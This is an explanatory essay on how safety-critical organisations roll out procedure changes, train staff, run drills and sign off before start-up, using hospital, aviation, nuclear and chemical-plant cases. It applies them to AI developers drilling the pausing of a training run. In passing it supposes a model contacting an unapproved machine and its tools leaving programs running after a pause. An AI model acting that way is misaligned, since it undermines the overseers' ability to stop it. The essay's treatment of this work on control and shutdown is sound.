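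The gap protects operators in another way, because an employer can't fairly discipline someone for breaking a rule she had no chance to read. Fixed dates also group changes, and people are more likely to study one set of changes a month than a dozen separate emails.

The disadvantage is that a known hazard stays in place until the effective date. A company that has just found a dangerous fault can't wait 28 days, and may need an interim restriction. Even then, issuing an instruction on Thursday for Monday morning is better than making it binding as soon as it arrives, when half the staff may be asleep. Aviation handles short-notice and temporary changes with separate notices called NOTAMs, which may reach a crew just hours before a flight.

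### What each method of delivery proves

An organisation that emails or posts an instruction to everyone can prove that it sent the instruction, but this doesn't show that people read it. An automatic receipt shows only that the message reached an inbox, and people can acknowledge an email without reading past the subject line.

Under *read-and-sign*, each operator signs or clicks to confirm that she has read the new version. The records show who has not signed, which is useful the day before a launch. A signature is weak evidence that she read the procedure and no evidence that she understood it, because a click takes a second. It also shifts blame onto the operator, so an employer may be satisfied with signatures for reasons unrelated to safety.

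A supervisor who explains a procedure change at the start of a shift can prove only that people attended. But a briefing lets operators raise problems, such as the night shift having no access to the stop control, which they can't do on a signature sheet. The quality of the briefing depends on the supervisor, and a message passed down through several briefings can change.

The organisation can also withdraw the old version. This is the easiest of the four to verify, because an inspector can open a cupboard or search a shared drive. But operators may still follow the old rule out of habit or keep a copy in a locker. Withdrawal works best when it removes something they can't work without. In 2004, an English safety alert dealt with overdoses of methotrexate, a drug sold in 2.5 and 10-milligram tablets that people could confuse. Some local health bodies changed family doctors' software so that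 it could not prescribe the larger tablet. One that relied on visits and persuasion instead reported that a surgery had gone back to prescribing the 10-milligram tablets soon after passing its check.

### Whether safety alerts reached the wards

For *A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines*, Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues (2007) followed the methotrexate alert and ten others through the National Health Service (NHS). They visited 41 English health organisations in 2006 and 2007, interviewed managers, nurses and ambulance staff, and checked storerooms and patients' records. Since 2004 a central system had emailed each alert to a liaison officer in every organisation, who passed it to the relevant managers and reported back when the managers had acted.

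The alerts reached senior hospital managers quickly, and 33 of 50 said they received one within two days. Below that level, delivery depended on local habits. Only 34% of ward managers got alerts directly from the liaison officer, and the rest relied on channels such as meetings, bulletins and folders. The liaison officer, middle managers and ward managers each removed alerts they thought irrelevant, so one person's mistake could keep an alert from everyone below. Community nurses were supposed to read and initial each relevant alert, but one team leader said pressure of work made this unlikely. Five of the 22 ambulance staff interviewed said they had never seen an alert.

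An alert issued in May 2005 shows how the filtering could go wrong. It concerned "needle-free intravascular connectors", small fittings that let a nurse attach a syringe to a patient's drip without a needle. Several manufacturers had changed their instructions, especially on how long a connector could stay in use, and the regulator wanted staff to have the current versions. Nurses used the connectors on almost every ward, but they called them bungs or used a brand name. Few nurses recognised the official term, and most of the people deciding where to send the alert didn't recognise it either. Most hospitals classified the alert as irrelevant. Lowson and colleagues found only three organisations that had acted on it, and at one of them a purchasing manager had recognised the device because she used to be a nurse.

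Nurses who did get the regulator's alert would have struggled to follow it, because it told people to read instructions that most of them could not get. The instructions came on one sheet in each box of 50 connectors, and supply staff emptied the boxes into plastic tubs before the connectors reached the ward. The researchers found the sheet on one ward, where the staff had never heard of the alert. In another hospital, a manager had laminated the sheet and put it up in treatment rooms, but it didn't cover how long a connector could stay in use or how many times it could be used.

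Hospitals reported better compliance with the alert on feeding tubes. A tube that runs through the nose to the stomach can end up in a lung, and feeding through it can then kill the patient. In February 2005, the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to test fluid from the tube with pH paper, which measures acidity, and to feed only at a pH of 5.5 or below. It also told them to stop using litmus paper and the "whoosh test", in which nurses blew air down the tube and listened for it. Every hospital in the study claimed to have acted, but 8% of the ward managers interviewed still used the whoosh test when inserting a tube, and 17% did no test before a feed. The researchers saw litmus paper on 16 wards. Of 130 people who answered a question about the safe range for pH paper, 40 didn't know it and five gave an unsafe range of 7 to 9.

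Some of the 40 rarely used these tubes, and others may have relied on the colour chart on the packet, so the figures probably overstate the danger. But the interviewee was usually the nurse in charge, so the figures don't come from the least informed staff. Hospitals had also introduced errors when they rewrote the alert as local policy. One hospital's policy, displayed on every ward, left out the word "not" and so recommended using the whoosh test on its own. A community health organisation's policy said that pH paper turns from blue to red, as litmus does.

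A third alert concerned latex allergy. Inspectors had already pressed hospitals about the risk that latex gloves posed to staff, but the new alert also covered patients, who could react to latex in other equipment. In *Making patients safer*, Lankshear, Lowson and colleagues (2008) report that most staff knew about gloves, but only 20% knew which types of common equipment could harm a sensitive patient. People who recognise a topic may assume they already know what an alert says, so a line at the top stating what had changed might have helped.

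The real situation was probably worse than the study suggests. About a third of the organisations approached took part. They knew which alerts the researchers would ask about, and the hospitals chose the wards. Some staff said they had received an alert only in the weeks before the visit, years after its publication. However, some organisations volunteered because they thought their systems were poor.

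Lowson and colleagues recommended putting the main message in the title of each alert and giving front-line staff a version no longer than a page. They also found that alerts about a specific piece of equipment were usually easier to carry out than alerts that asked people to change how they worked. An earlier alert aimed to limit where hospitals kept concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill if injected by mistake, so Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues could check the response partly by physical inspection (*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, 2005). Lankshear, Lowson and Weingart found that pharmacists were much more aware of medication alerts than physicians were (*An assessment of the quality and impact of NPSA medication safety outputs*, 2011).

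NHS England (2014) later introduced a three-stage version of the alert system, modelled partly on aviation, to send urgent warnings faster and provide teaching materials. NHS Somerset's *Management of National Patient Safety Alerts* (2023) requires an executive to oversee the work before anyone records an alert as completed. The charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA) counted 2,124 cases of non-compliance in 2010 and 141 in 2014 (*Patient safety alerts*). The NHS also issued fewer alerts over that period, so the drop alone doesn't show that hospitals became better at following them.

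### The runway notice that two pilots forgot

The right people can also receive a notice in words they understand and forget it by the time they need it. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was approaching San Francisco, where runways 28 Left and 28 Right lie side by side. The airport had scheduled the left runway to close at 23:00, and the crew had permission to land on the right one. They thought they were looking at both runways and lined up with what seemed to be the right one, but it was a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. They broke off the landing and passed over the second airliner at about 60 feet.

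The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) that the crew had two chances to learn of the runway closure. The first was a notice in the papers they received before departure, and the second was an airport information message they reviewed in flight. The first officer couldn't remember reading the notice. The captain said he had seen it, but he flew as though both runways were open. Both men remembered reviewing the message, but neither remembered the part about the runway.

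The notice was one item in ten pages of notices. Max Trescott's *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018), by a pilot who writes about aviation, reproduces it with the word "NEW" in front. That label would help a reader looking for recent changes, but it didn't indicate that this change affected the crew's landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots had reported for duty about ten hours before the incident. By the time it occurred, the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours.

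The NTSB listed Air Canada's ineffective presentation of the notices and the approach procedure among the contributing causes. The procedure required the first officer to tune a radio aid by hand, which would have given the crew a second way to check their alignment. He missed the step, and the captain, who was supposed to check his entries, didn't notice. The NTSB also cited fatigue and the crew's expectation of seeing the airport as it usually looked, so a better-designed notice might not have been enough.

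It identified a need for equipment that warns pilots when they are not lined up with a runway, and for a better way to signal that one of two parallel runways is closed. These measures work at the moment of landing, without requiring the crew to remember anything. For an on-call engineer, the equivalent would be to put the instruction in the alert, with a link to the stop control, so she doesn't have to recall an email from September.

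### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had registered the aircraft's nose as too high, and a software function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive giving operators three days to add the instruction to their flight manuals. If an aircraft trimmed itself nose-down and showed one or more listed symptoms, pilots were to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that MCAS controlled. They were to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, leave it off for the rest of the flight and adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. A note added that, before switching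 off the motor, pilots could use the electric trim switches on the control column to relieve the heavy forces on it. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later.

Of the six parts, the action, role and authority were clear. The trigger was harder to use because Boeing listed nine possible symptoms, and some of them, such as disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed readings, also called for other checklists. Boeing put the advice to trim electrically before using the cutout switches in a note and worded it as an option, although the hand wheel could become too heavy to turn at high speed.

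Ethiopian Airlines said in March 2019 that it had briefed its 737 MAX pilots on the directive and added the contents to its manuals. It also said its 737 MAX simulator could not reproduce a problem with MCAS. Regulators had required pilots moving from the previous 737 to take only a computer-based course, and Boeing's version did not cover MCAS. The airline's pilots had therefore received the instruction but could not have practised handling the failure it addressed.

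On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had begun giving false readings just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position, the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the electric motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

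In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and listed Boeing's inadequate training for pilots changing to the 737 MAX among the contributing factors. The American investigators agreed about MCAS, but in their published comments they wanted the cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust. They also faulted the airline for not making sure its pilots were ready to respond as the bulletin and the directive required. The French investigators' comments also criticised the crew for not using enough electric trim and not reducing thrust, and added that the crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first acted. The Ethiopians blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault dating from its production, while the Americans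 blamed an impact with a foreign object, probably a bird.

Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the United States certified the aircraft, so investigators from both countries had a stake in the findings. The French had less at stake, which lends some support to the criticism of the crew. But the accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the crew carried out the main action in the bulletin and missed the step that Boeing had put in a note. Boeing could have written that step as a numbered instruction, and the airline could have drilled it as part of the general runaway procedure, even without simulating an MCAS fault. Nobody can be sure that either change would have saved the flight, because the pilots had only minutes to act and a stall warning was shaking the captain's control column for nearly all of that time.

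## Training people and drilling them

An operator can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out in time, especially if she has had no way to practise for the emergency it covers. Ethiopian Airlines' 737 MAX pilots were in that position. Training is supposed to give people the ability to act, and drills test whether they have it. American nuclear plants have one of the most complete methods for both, much of it developed after the Three Mile Island accident.

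### How a nuclear plant decides what to teach

US regulations require nuclear plants to use a *systems approach to training*, a cycle of analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* (July 2026), a draft guide for Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewers, explains what each phase should produce.

In the analysis phase, trainers first ask whether training is the right remedy. If someone has performed badly, the cause may be faulty equipment or a poor procedure, and a course won't fix either. Trainers also return to this phase when a procedure changes, because they have to compare the new version with the existing course and find what the course lacks.

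They then list the tasks in the job and choose which ones to teach, traditionally by rating each for difficulty, importance and frequency. Pausing an AI training run belongs in both the first course and the refreshers because it is important and rare, even though it may take only one click. The NRC draft warns against leaving this analysis to one expert and advises starting with too much detail, because experts find it hard to notice what is missing.

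In the design phase, trainers write objectives, each with an action, a condition and a standard. In one of the guide's examples, a loss-of-coolant accident begins while the plant is at full power, and the trainee must start the emergency cooling system according to the procedure within a set number of minutes. For an on-call engineer, an objective might be to pause the run within ten minutes, without asking anyone's permission, when an alert wakes her and she is working from home on her own laptop. The condition matters because an engineer who has only practised at her desk may find that the stop control doesn't work from her home network.

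The test must match the action in the objective. If the objective is to control a flow of water by hand, the trainee must do that, and setting up or watching the equipment doesn't count. Similarly, a multiple-choice quiz about the pause policy cannot show that an engineer can pause a run.

Development means preparing the materials and exams, and implementation means teaching the course. Evaluation covers the trainees' results and, later, their performance on the job. This cycle is a lot of work for a whole reactor crew, but a company changing a single instruction could complete the first three phases in the five days the earlier schedule allowed for preparing training.

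### The requalification cycle for reactor operators

An American reactor operator's licence lasts six years, but the operator must keep requalifying throughout. eCFR's *Title 10* (the online federal energy regulations) requires a training programme that lasts no more than 24 months and restarts promptly when it ends. Each operator must pass a comprehensive written exam and a yearly operating test. An operator who fails may have to complete more training before returning to licensed duties.

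Under the standard programme, operators must practise twelve events every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and another fifteen, such as a break in a main steam line, every two years. They can practise some of these on the plant's own controls and the rest on a simulator. A plant can replace the standard programme with its own if it uses the systems approach and the NRC approves. According to the Federal Register (1994), the rule that set the simulator requirements took effect in May 1987, eight years after the Three Mile Island accident.

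To stay qualified, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, as well as keep up her training. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers, before she can work alone again. An AI company could apply the same idea to an engineer returning from parental leave, whose training record may be complete even though the tools have changed twice since she last used them.

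The cycle depends on things few AI companies have, such as a stable design and a simulator that copies the control room. Reactor operators also spend much of their working time in training. An on-call software engineer usually has other duties, so her employer has to decide which of them to cut back to make time for training.

### Briefing, supervised practice or simulation

A briefing is enough for a fact that people can use without practice, such as a new phone number. Supervised practice is better for actions that people can perform safely on the real system. Simulation is for conditions that would be too dangerous or expensive to create deliberately. The simulator has to resemble the real controls, or people will learn habits that don't work on the real system.

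Researchers disagree about how much the method matters. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies covering 20,991 people and sorted the training into three levels of engagement: lectures, pamphlets and videos; programmed instruction and feedback; and hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which trainees copy a demonstration. With more engaging methods, knowledge increased more, and accidents, illnesses and injuries fell more. A later paper, *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, describes the results for behaviour at work as mixed. It is also a source for the often repeated claim that the most engaging methods are about three times as effective as the least.

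*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomised trials, and found 22. This was a stricter standard than that of Burke's team, who had used quasi-experiments, where researchers don't assign people to training at random. Only four trials of adequate quality compared more engaging training with less engaging training. Occupational Health at Work's *OSH training* (2012) summarised the result as insufficient evidence that the more engaging kind worked better.

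Four trials are too few to show that the methods are equally good. In the larger collection, companies that pay for hands-on courses may also give them more time or hire better trainers, which could account for some of the threefold difference. Weinstock and Slatin criticised the review, and Robson's team replied in *Response to Weinstock and Slatin's (2012) critique of IWH-NIOSH systematic review* (2013) that its views had been misunderstood, especially on "empowerment" training, which encourages workers to press for safer conditions.

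Robson's team found strong evidence that training changes behaviour. The median effect was 1.09 standard deviations, so the average trained worker behaved more safely than about 86% of untrained ones. The median effect on symptoms, injuries and illnesses was about zero. In one trial, supermarket workers spent 15 minutes learning and practising the safe use of box cutters. That counts as highly engaging training, but the researchers could not detect an effect on injuries a year later. Most programmes in the review were similarly modest, with a single session that often lasted less than an hour.

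A newer analysis, *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It combined 100 samples and found that gains ranged from 0.25 standard deviations for voluntary efforts, such as promoting safety programmes, to 0.87 for knowledge. A company that measures its training with a quiz is therefore probably measuring the outcome that improves most. Fifty-nine of the samples had no control group, so other changes at work may explain part of the gains. Hutchinson and colleagues found only three studies that reported accidents or injuries, too few to analyse.

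*Beyond Safety Training* (Bieder, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) took up a question from industrial firms that had put more and more into safety training and seen no tangible results. Accidents in those industries may already be so rare that an improvement is hard to detect. The book also suggests that some safety work serves to satisfy outsiders, and a company doing it for that purpose has little reason to check whether it works.

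Practice prepares an engineer to stop a training run better than a briefing does, regardless of which method works better on average. She has to act within a time limit, and she can only find out whether her account has permission to stop the run by trying it. A ten-minute briefing beforehand can cover the reasons for the rule.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined the results of 53 articles on how well people retain skills without practice. Within a day of training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people do just after training. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and skills that depended on accuracy faster than skills that depended on speed. An engineer will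 therefore probably forget which alerts call for the stop control before she forgets how to press it.

Resuscitation is a closer comparison, because hospital staff need the skill rarely and without warning. Yang and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of advanced life support and found that staff's knowledge and skills declined between six months and a year after training, with skills fading faster. Certificates in resuscitation commonly last two years.

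Anderson and colleagues (2019) compared shorter intervals in a randomised trial of CPR (chest compressions and rescue breathing). They assigned people to practise every month, or every three, six or twelve months, and tested them after a year. In the monthly group, 58% gave excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the twelve-month group. Only 26 people in the monthly group completed the trial, against 46 to 48 in each of the others. If the keenest people were the most likely to finish, the monthly result overstates the benefit of practising that often. "Excellent" was also a demanding standard, and many people who fell short of it could still have given useful help.

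Neither body of research gives an interval between drills for pausing a training run, but a company can estimate its own. Suppose it wants at least 90% of its on-call engineers to be able to pause a run in time. Right after training, 95% can. In an unannounced test three months later, with no practice in between, 80% can. If the decline is steady, that is a loss of five percentage points a month, and the share would fall below 90% after one month. Forgetting is often fastest at the start, so even a month between drills may be too long.

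Practice can take five minutes, so it can be held monthly, which would be impractical for a course. The start of an on-call week is also a natural time for it. If each engineer is on call one week in eight and pauses a practice run at the start of her week, she never goes more than eight weeks without practice, and the skill is fresh when she needs it. The company can then test people late in their on-call week to see if that is often enough. Longer legal intervals, such as the three years between refresher courses in the American chemical-plant rule, are maximums and are a poor guide to how long people remember.

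### What different drills can reveal

In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through an invented emergency. It takes a few hours and risks nothing. It is a good way to discover that two managers each believe they make the final decision, or that the plan relies on someone who has left. It can't show how long anything takes, because participants only say "I would pause the run" and don't actually pause it.

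In a *functional exercise*, people do their actual jobs with their real phones, accounts and software, and only the emergency is simulated. This exposes problems such as missing permissions and dead phone numbers. A *full-scale exercise* adds the movement of people and equipment, usually across several organisations, as when a nuclear plant practises with the local police and hospitals. It can reveal conflicts between plans that each work alone, such as three teams all counting on the same expert, but it is expensive and hard to repeat.

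Google has run large exercises of this kind on its own systems for years. Kripa Krishnan, who managed them, described in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) how the company tested an emergency conference call. In the first attempt, only one person found the plan and joined the call at the right time. In the next exercise, more than 100 people followed the plan correctly, but the line could take only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed all three problems.

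Organisers also have to decide whether to warn people about a drill. An announced drill is the right way to start with a new procedure, because it shows whether operators can do the task when they are ready for it. Later drills can be unannounced to test whether operators will do it when they aren't expecting to, such as on a Sunday night. However, unannounced drills can disrupt people's sleep, and people who have just been through several drills may assume that the next alert is another.

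Staff can also mistake a drill for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started a missile-alert drill without notice during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also included the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee, who later said he had believed it was real, sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. A surprise drill therefore needs at least one person on each shift who knows about it, and a phrase that everyone recognises as the signal for a real emergency.

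### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

The operators of the first reactor at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had never used one of its cooling devices, the *isolation condenser*. This is a tank of water above the reactor. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in the tank, turns back into water and runs down into the reactor. The device needs no pump, but the valves on its pipes need electricity to open and close.

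After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and its two condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators turned them off after about ten minutes, as the procedure required, and then ran one in short bursts. At about 15:37 the tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the power, including the batteries that supplied the control room's instruments. The condenser happened to be off then, and the loss of battery power also triggered a signal that closed its valves, a precaution against a broken pipe. Without instruments, the operators couldn't tell whether the reactor had any cooling.

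The Japanese government's investigation committee found in its interim report of December 2011 that none of the operators on duty had ever run the condenser before that day. Older colleagues had told them that a working one blew steam out of the building's wall with a great roar. Late that afternoon, staff at the site's emergency centre believed the condenser was working. When some indicator lights came back at about 18:18, the operators opened the valves and saw steam, which soon stopped. They feared the tank had run dry and closed a valve again seven minutes after opening it. The tank still held plenty of water when TEPCO, the plant's owner, checked it that autumn. The emergency centre did not learn that the operators had closed the valve, and continued to assume the reactor had cooling.

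A crew that had rehearsed a loss of battery power would have known that it closes the valves. They could have told the emergency centre at 15:40 to assume the reactor had no cooling. Fire engines did not begin pumping water into it until the early hours of the next day, and a clear warning might have brought that forward. Practice still might not have saved the reactor. By TEPCO's later calculations, the fuel was already uncovered by early evening, and without power the crew might not have been able to open all the valves.

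A plant could have rehearsed the condenser's normal operation and still missed this problem, because its crew needed to practise working without instruments. The equivalent for an AI developer is a drill in which the run's status page is down and the engineer has to find another way to stop the run and confirm that it has stopped.

### A drill for stopping a training run at night

The sample instruction in the previous section requires the on-call engineer to pause the run within ten minutes of the alert. The deputy takes over if she hasn't acknowledged the alert after five minutes.

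The company sets up a small practice run with the same alerts, accounts and stop control as its largest runs. At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, a harmless script on that run contacts a machine that is not on the approved list. Only the organiser and one senior manager know about the drill. The logs record the following times.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:10:00 | The script contacts the unlisted machine |
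| 03:12:00 | The alert system pages the on-call engineer |
| 03:17:00 | She has not answered, and the system pages the deputy |
| 03:18:30 | The deputy acknowledges the page |
| 03:22:00 | He has logged in and opened the status page |
| 03:24:10 | He presses the stop control |
| 03:24:45 | The last process ends and network traffic stops |
| 03:31:00 | The duty safety manager answers the phone |

The run stopped 12 minutes and 45 seconds after the alert, so the company missed its limit. The deputy took just over two minutes to decide, from opening the page to pressing stop, but a manager who saw only the total might send him for retraining. Waiting for the first engineer took five minutes, and logging in took three and a half. If the system paged both people at once, the drill would take 7 minutes and 45 seconds. If the deputy could also press stop from his phone, it would take 4 minutes and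 15 seconds. Whoever runs the software would need to make both changes.

The drill also exposes a gap in the instruction. The engineer has ten minutes from the alert, but it's unclear whether the deputy has the same deadline or ten minutes from his own page. The deputy could reasonably believe he finished with more than two minutes to spare. Nobody reviewing the text had noticed this, and the company should clarify the deputy's deadline before the next drill.

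The organiser should take the end time from network logs, since a status page may show "paused" as soon as it has sent the command, even if the model is still running. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. A model's tools may also have started programs on other machines that keep running after the pause. The organiser should also test the restart by asking a researcher to try it without the safety manager's approval. If the restart works, the manager's approval is not actually required.

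Later drills can make the decision harder. A colleague playing the research lead might phone the deputy and say that the run is two days from finishing and the alert is surely a mistake. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the people running the drill would instead have to give the team reassuring but inconclusive evidence and see whether they pause. In some drills the alert should really be false, or the staff will learn that the right answer is always to stop.

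### What a string of successes proves

Even if the company fixes these problems, runs 12 more drills, and the staff pause the run in time in every one, the procedure could still have a fairly high failure rate.

If the chance of failure in any one drill is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

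(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A team that passes all 12 drills could still have a failure rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. A team with that failure rate would pass all 12 about once in every 20 attempts. To bring the upper limit below 5%, the company needs 59 successes with no failures, because 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly more than 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is slightly less. To bring it below 1%, the company needs 299. One failure in 12 drills raises the limit to about 34%, and the company would then need 93 drills with only that one failure to get below 5%.

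The calculation assumes that every drill has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect another. If the same three engineers do all 12 drills, the results describe only those three, and their chance of failure is likely to fall as they practice. The calculation also assumes that the company fixed the number of drills and the definition of success beforehand, and counted every drill. A company that keeps running drills until it gets 12 successes in a row, and reports only those, has shown much less. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that drills resemble real emergencies. Drills held only on weekday afternoons provide little evidence of how people would respond at three on a Sunday morning, however many drills there are.

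Few companies will run 59 full drills of one procedure, but they can run more frequent tests of the parts that are easy to test. A daily automated test of the paging system would reach 59 tests in two months. The full procedure still works only if every part does. If paging, logging in, deciding and stopping each fail 5% of the time, independently, all four succeed only 81% of the time.

Recording times also gives the company more information than counting passes. Twelve drills that all finish in about four minutes are much more reassuring than twelve that finish just inside the ten-minute limit, although both sets have the same pass rate. The company should study the slowest results first.

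### What AI developers and governments have rehearsed

The best documented AI exercises are two tabletop discussions from 2024. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They spent four hours discussing how to respond to a cyberattack involving an AI system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise, which Scale AI hosted in San Francisco that September. CISA used both to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government can share information about such incidents. The exercises tested that cooperation, but they could not have shown whether any developer could stop a model in ten minutes.

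Governments have published little since then that fills the gap. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal incident-response playbooks to cover AI, which would give agencies something to rehearse. RAND, an American research organisation, has run games in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. National AI safety institutes have held "joint testing exercises", but participants test models and do not practise an emergency response.

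OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how the organisation would behave under commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that applied through 2025, committed the company to run exercises for incident scenarios, including a pause in training when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Neither company appears to have published the results of such a drill, including how many people took part, how long they took and what went wrong.

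They may have run drills privately, and some details would help an attacker, but publishing the intervals in the table above would reveal very little. OpenAI's reported 35-second shutdown covers only the last and fastest interval. To judge readiness, a board member or inspector also needs the earlier intervals, from the first sign of trouble until a person decides to act, and should ask how many of the drills took place at night.

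## Signing off before start

Drill results are useful before a launch only if someone must review them and can hold the work back when they are poor. A *readiness gate* is a point that work may not pass until the results have been reviewed and a named person has signed off that the work meets stated conditions. If the work misses a condition, someone senior may grant a *waiver*, which is recorded permission to go ahead anyway.

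Since 1992, American chemical plants have had to complete a safety sign-off before starting up, and it covers the staff as well as the equipment. AI developers mostly design their own sign-offs, subject to a few legal requirements, and the ones they publish mainly cover the model.

### How the chemical-plant rule works

The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that hold more than set amounts of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. OSHA (1992), the federal workplace safety regulator, published it on 24 February of that year, and it took effect on 26 May. Plants had until 1997 to finish analysing the hazards of processes they were already running.

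The current text of eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* controls a change at two points. *Management of change* begins when someone proposes the change. Before going ahead, the company must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, health and the operating procedures, how long it needs, and who must authorise it. Replacing a worn pump with one that meets the same specification is exempt, but fitting one that moves twice as much liquid is not. Everyone whose job the change affects, including maintenance workers and contractors, must be "informed of, and trained in, the change prior to start-up".

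The last step is the *pre-startup safety review*, which a company must carry out for a new plant, and for a modified plant if the changes require updating the written record of its chemicals, equipment and safe limits. The review must confirm that the equipment matches the design, that the procedures for operating, maintenance and emergencies "are in place and are adequate", and that "training of each employee involved in operating a process has been completed".

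The words "each employee" mean that every operator must be trained, so a plant that has trained only 90% of them fails the review. An attendance sheet isn't enough, because the training record must show how the employer checked that each person understood the training. The procedures must also assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so a careful reviewer checks operators' authority as well as their knowledge.

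All this has to be done before dangerous chemicals enter the equipment, which may happen weeks before the plant sells anything. For an AI developer, the equivalent deadline is the start of a risky training run or evaluation.

The federal rule lets the employer choose who carries out the review. Section 7863 of the California Labor Code also requires reviews to include "knowledgeable operating employees", who are the most likely to know if, for example, the emergency procedure describes a control panel the plant has removed.

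### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

In the summer of 2008, Bayer CropScience shut down the unit that made the insecticide methomyl at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, to install a new computer control system and replace a corroded tank called the residue treater. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes what happened when the unit restarted.

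The residue treater broke down leftover methomyl in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. The reaction gives off heat. Operators were supposed to partly fill the tank with clean solvent and heat it to about 135°C before adding any methomyl. Methomyl that enters hot solvent gradually breaks down immediately, but in a cold, empty tank methomyl accumulates, and a large quantity can then react at the same time. *Interlocks*, which are automatic blocks in the control system, kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

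At about four in the morning on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the tank, which was nearly empty and unheated. The operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. The night crew did not tell the day crew that the tank was filling. That evening the pressure climbed, and two employees went to find out why. The tank exploded at 22:33, killing both. Investigators later estimated that it had held at least 40% methomyl, although the cooling system could cope with an average of only about 0.5%. The authorities told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

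Bayer had done a pre-startup review using an eight-page checklist of questions to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The team answered "yes" to the question of whether adequate operating procedures existed for the change. But the operators were working from an unsigned draft, marked as under review since November 2007, which did not explain how to run the unit on the new control system. The last approved version, from May 2006, was more than 1,000 pages long, with about 400 pages on running the unit, and many operators said they did not rely on it.

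The team also recorded equipment checks as complete, but during the start-up staff found one valve missing and another broken. The Board concluded that both faults helped send too much methomyl towards the tank. The team correctly answered "no" to the checklist question about whether the start-up would have enough technical support. It named two people to deal with the problem but set no date, and the start-up went ahead. On the night of the explosion, the unit's technical adviser had gone home after a ten-hour day, and the night shift had no adviser of its own.

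Training had the same weakness. When Bayer installed the same control system on a neighbouring unit in 2007, it gave operators four formal sessions and simulator practice. Managers assumed this experience would carry over to the methomyl process, which was harder to control. They offered operators time at the new console but did not require them to take it. The system also displayed some quantities in different units, so operators stuck paper conversion charts to the console, but some charts were not ready. One operator, describing the solvent mixture, told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing". The wrong mixture kept methomyl dissolved when it should have formed crystals, and the dissolved methomyl ended up in the residue treater.

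Managers had not set a deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running down and demand for the pesticide that Bayer made from it had risen. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week and looked forward to getting back to normal. A reorganisation had replaced shift supervisors with self-directed teams, and the Board found that the team itself decided to start the unit. Afterwards the staff could not say who had decided to feed the tank without first running clean solvent through it. No named person was responsible for confirming that the unit was ready, so the staff worked around each fault and continued the start-up.

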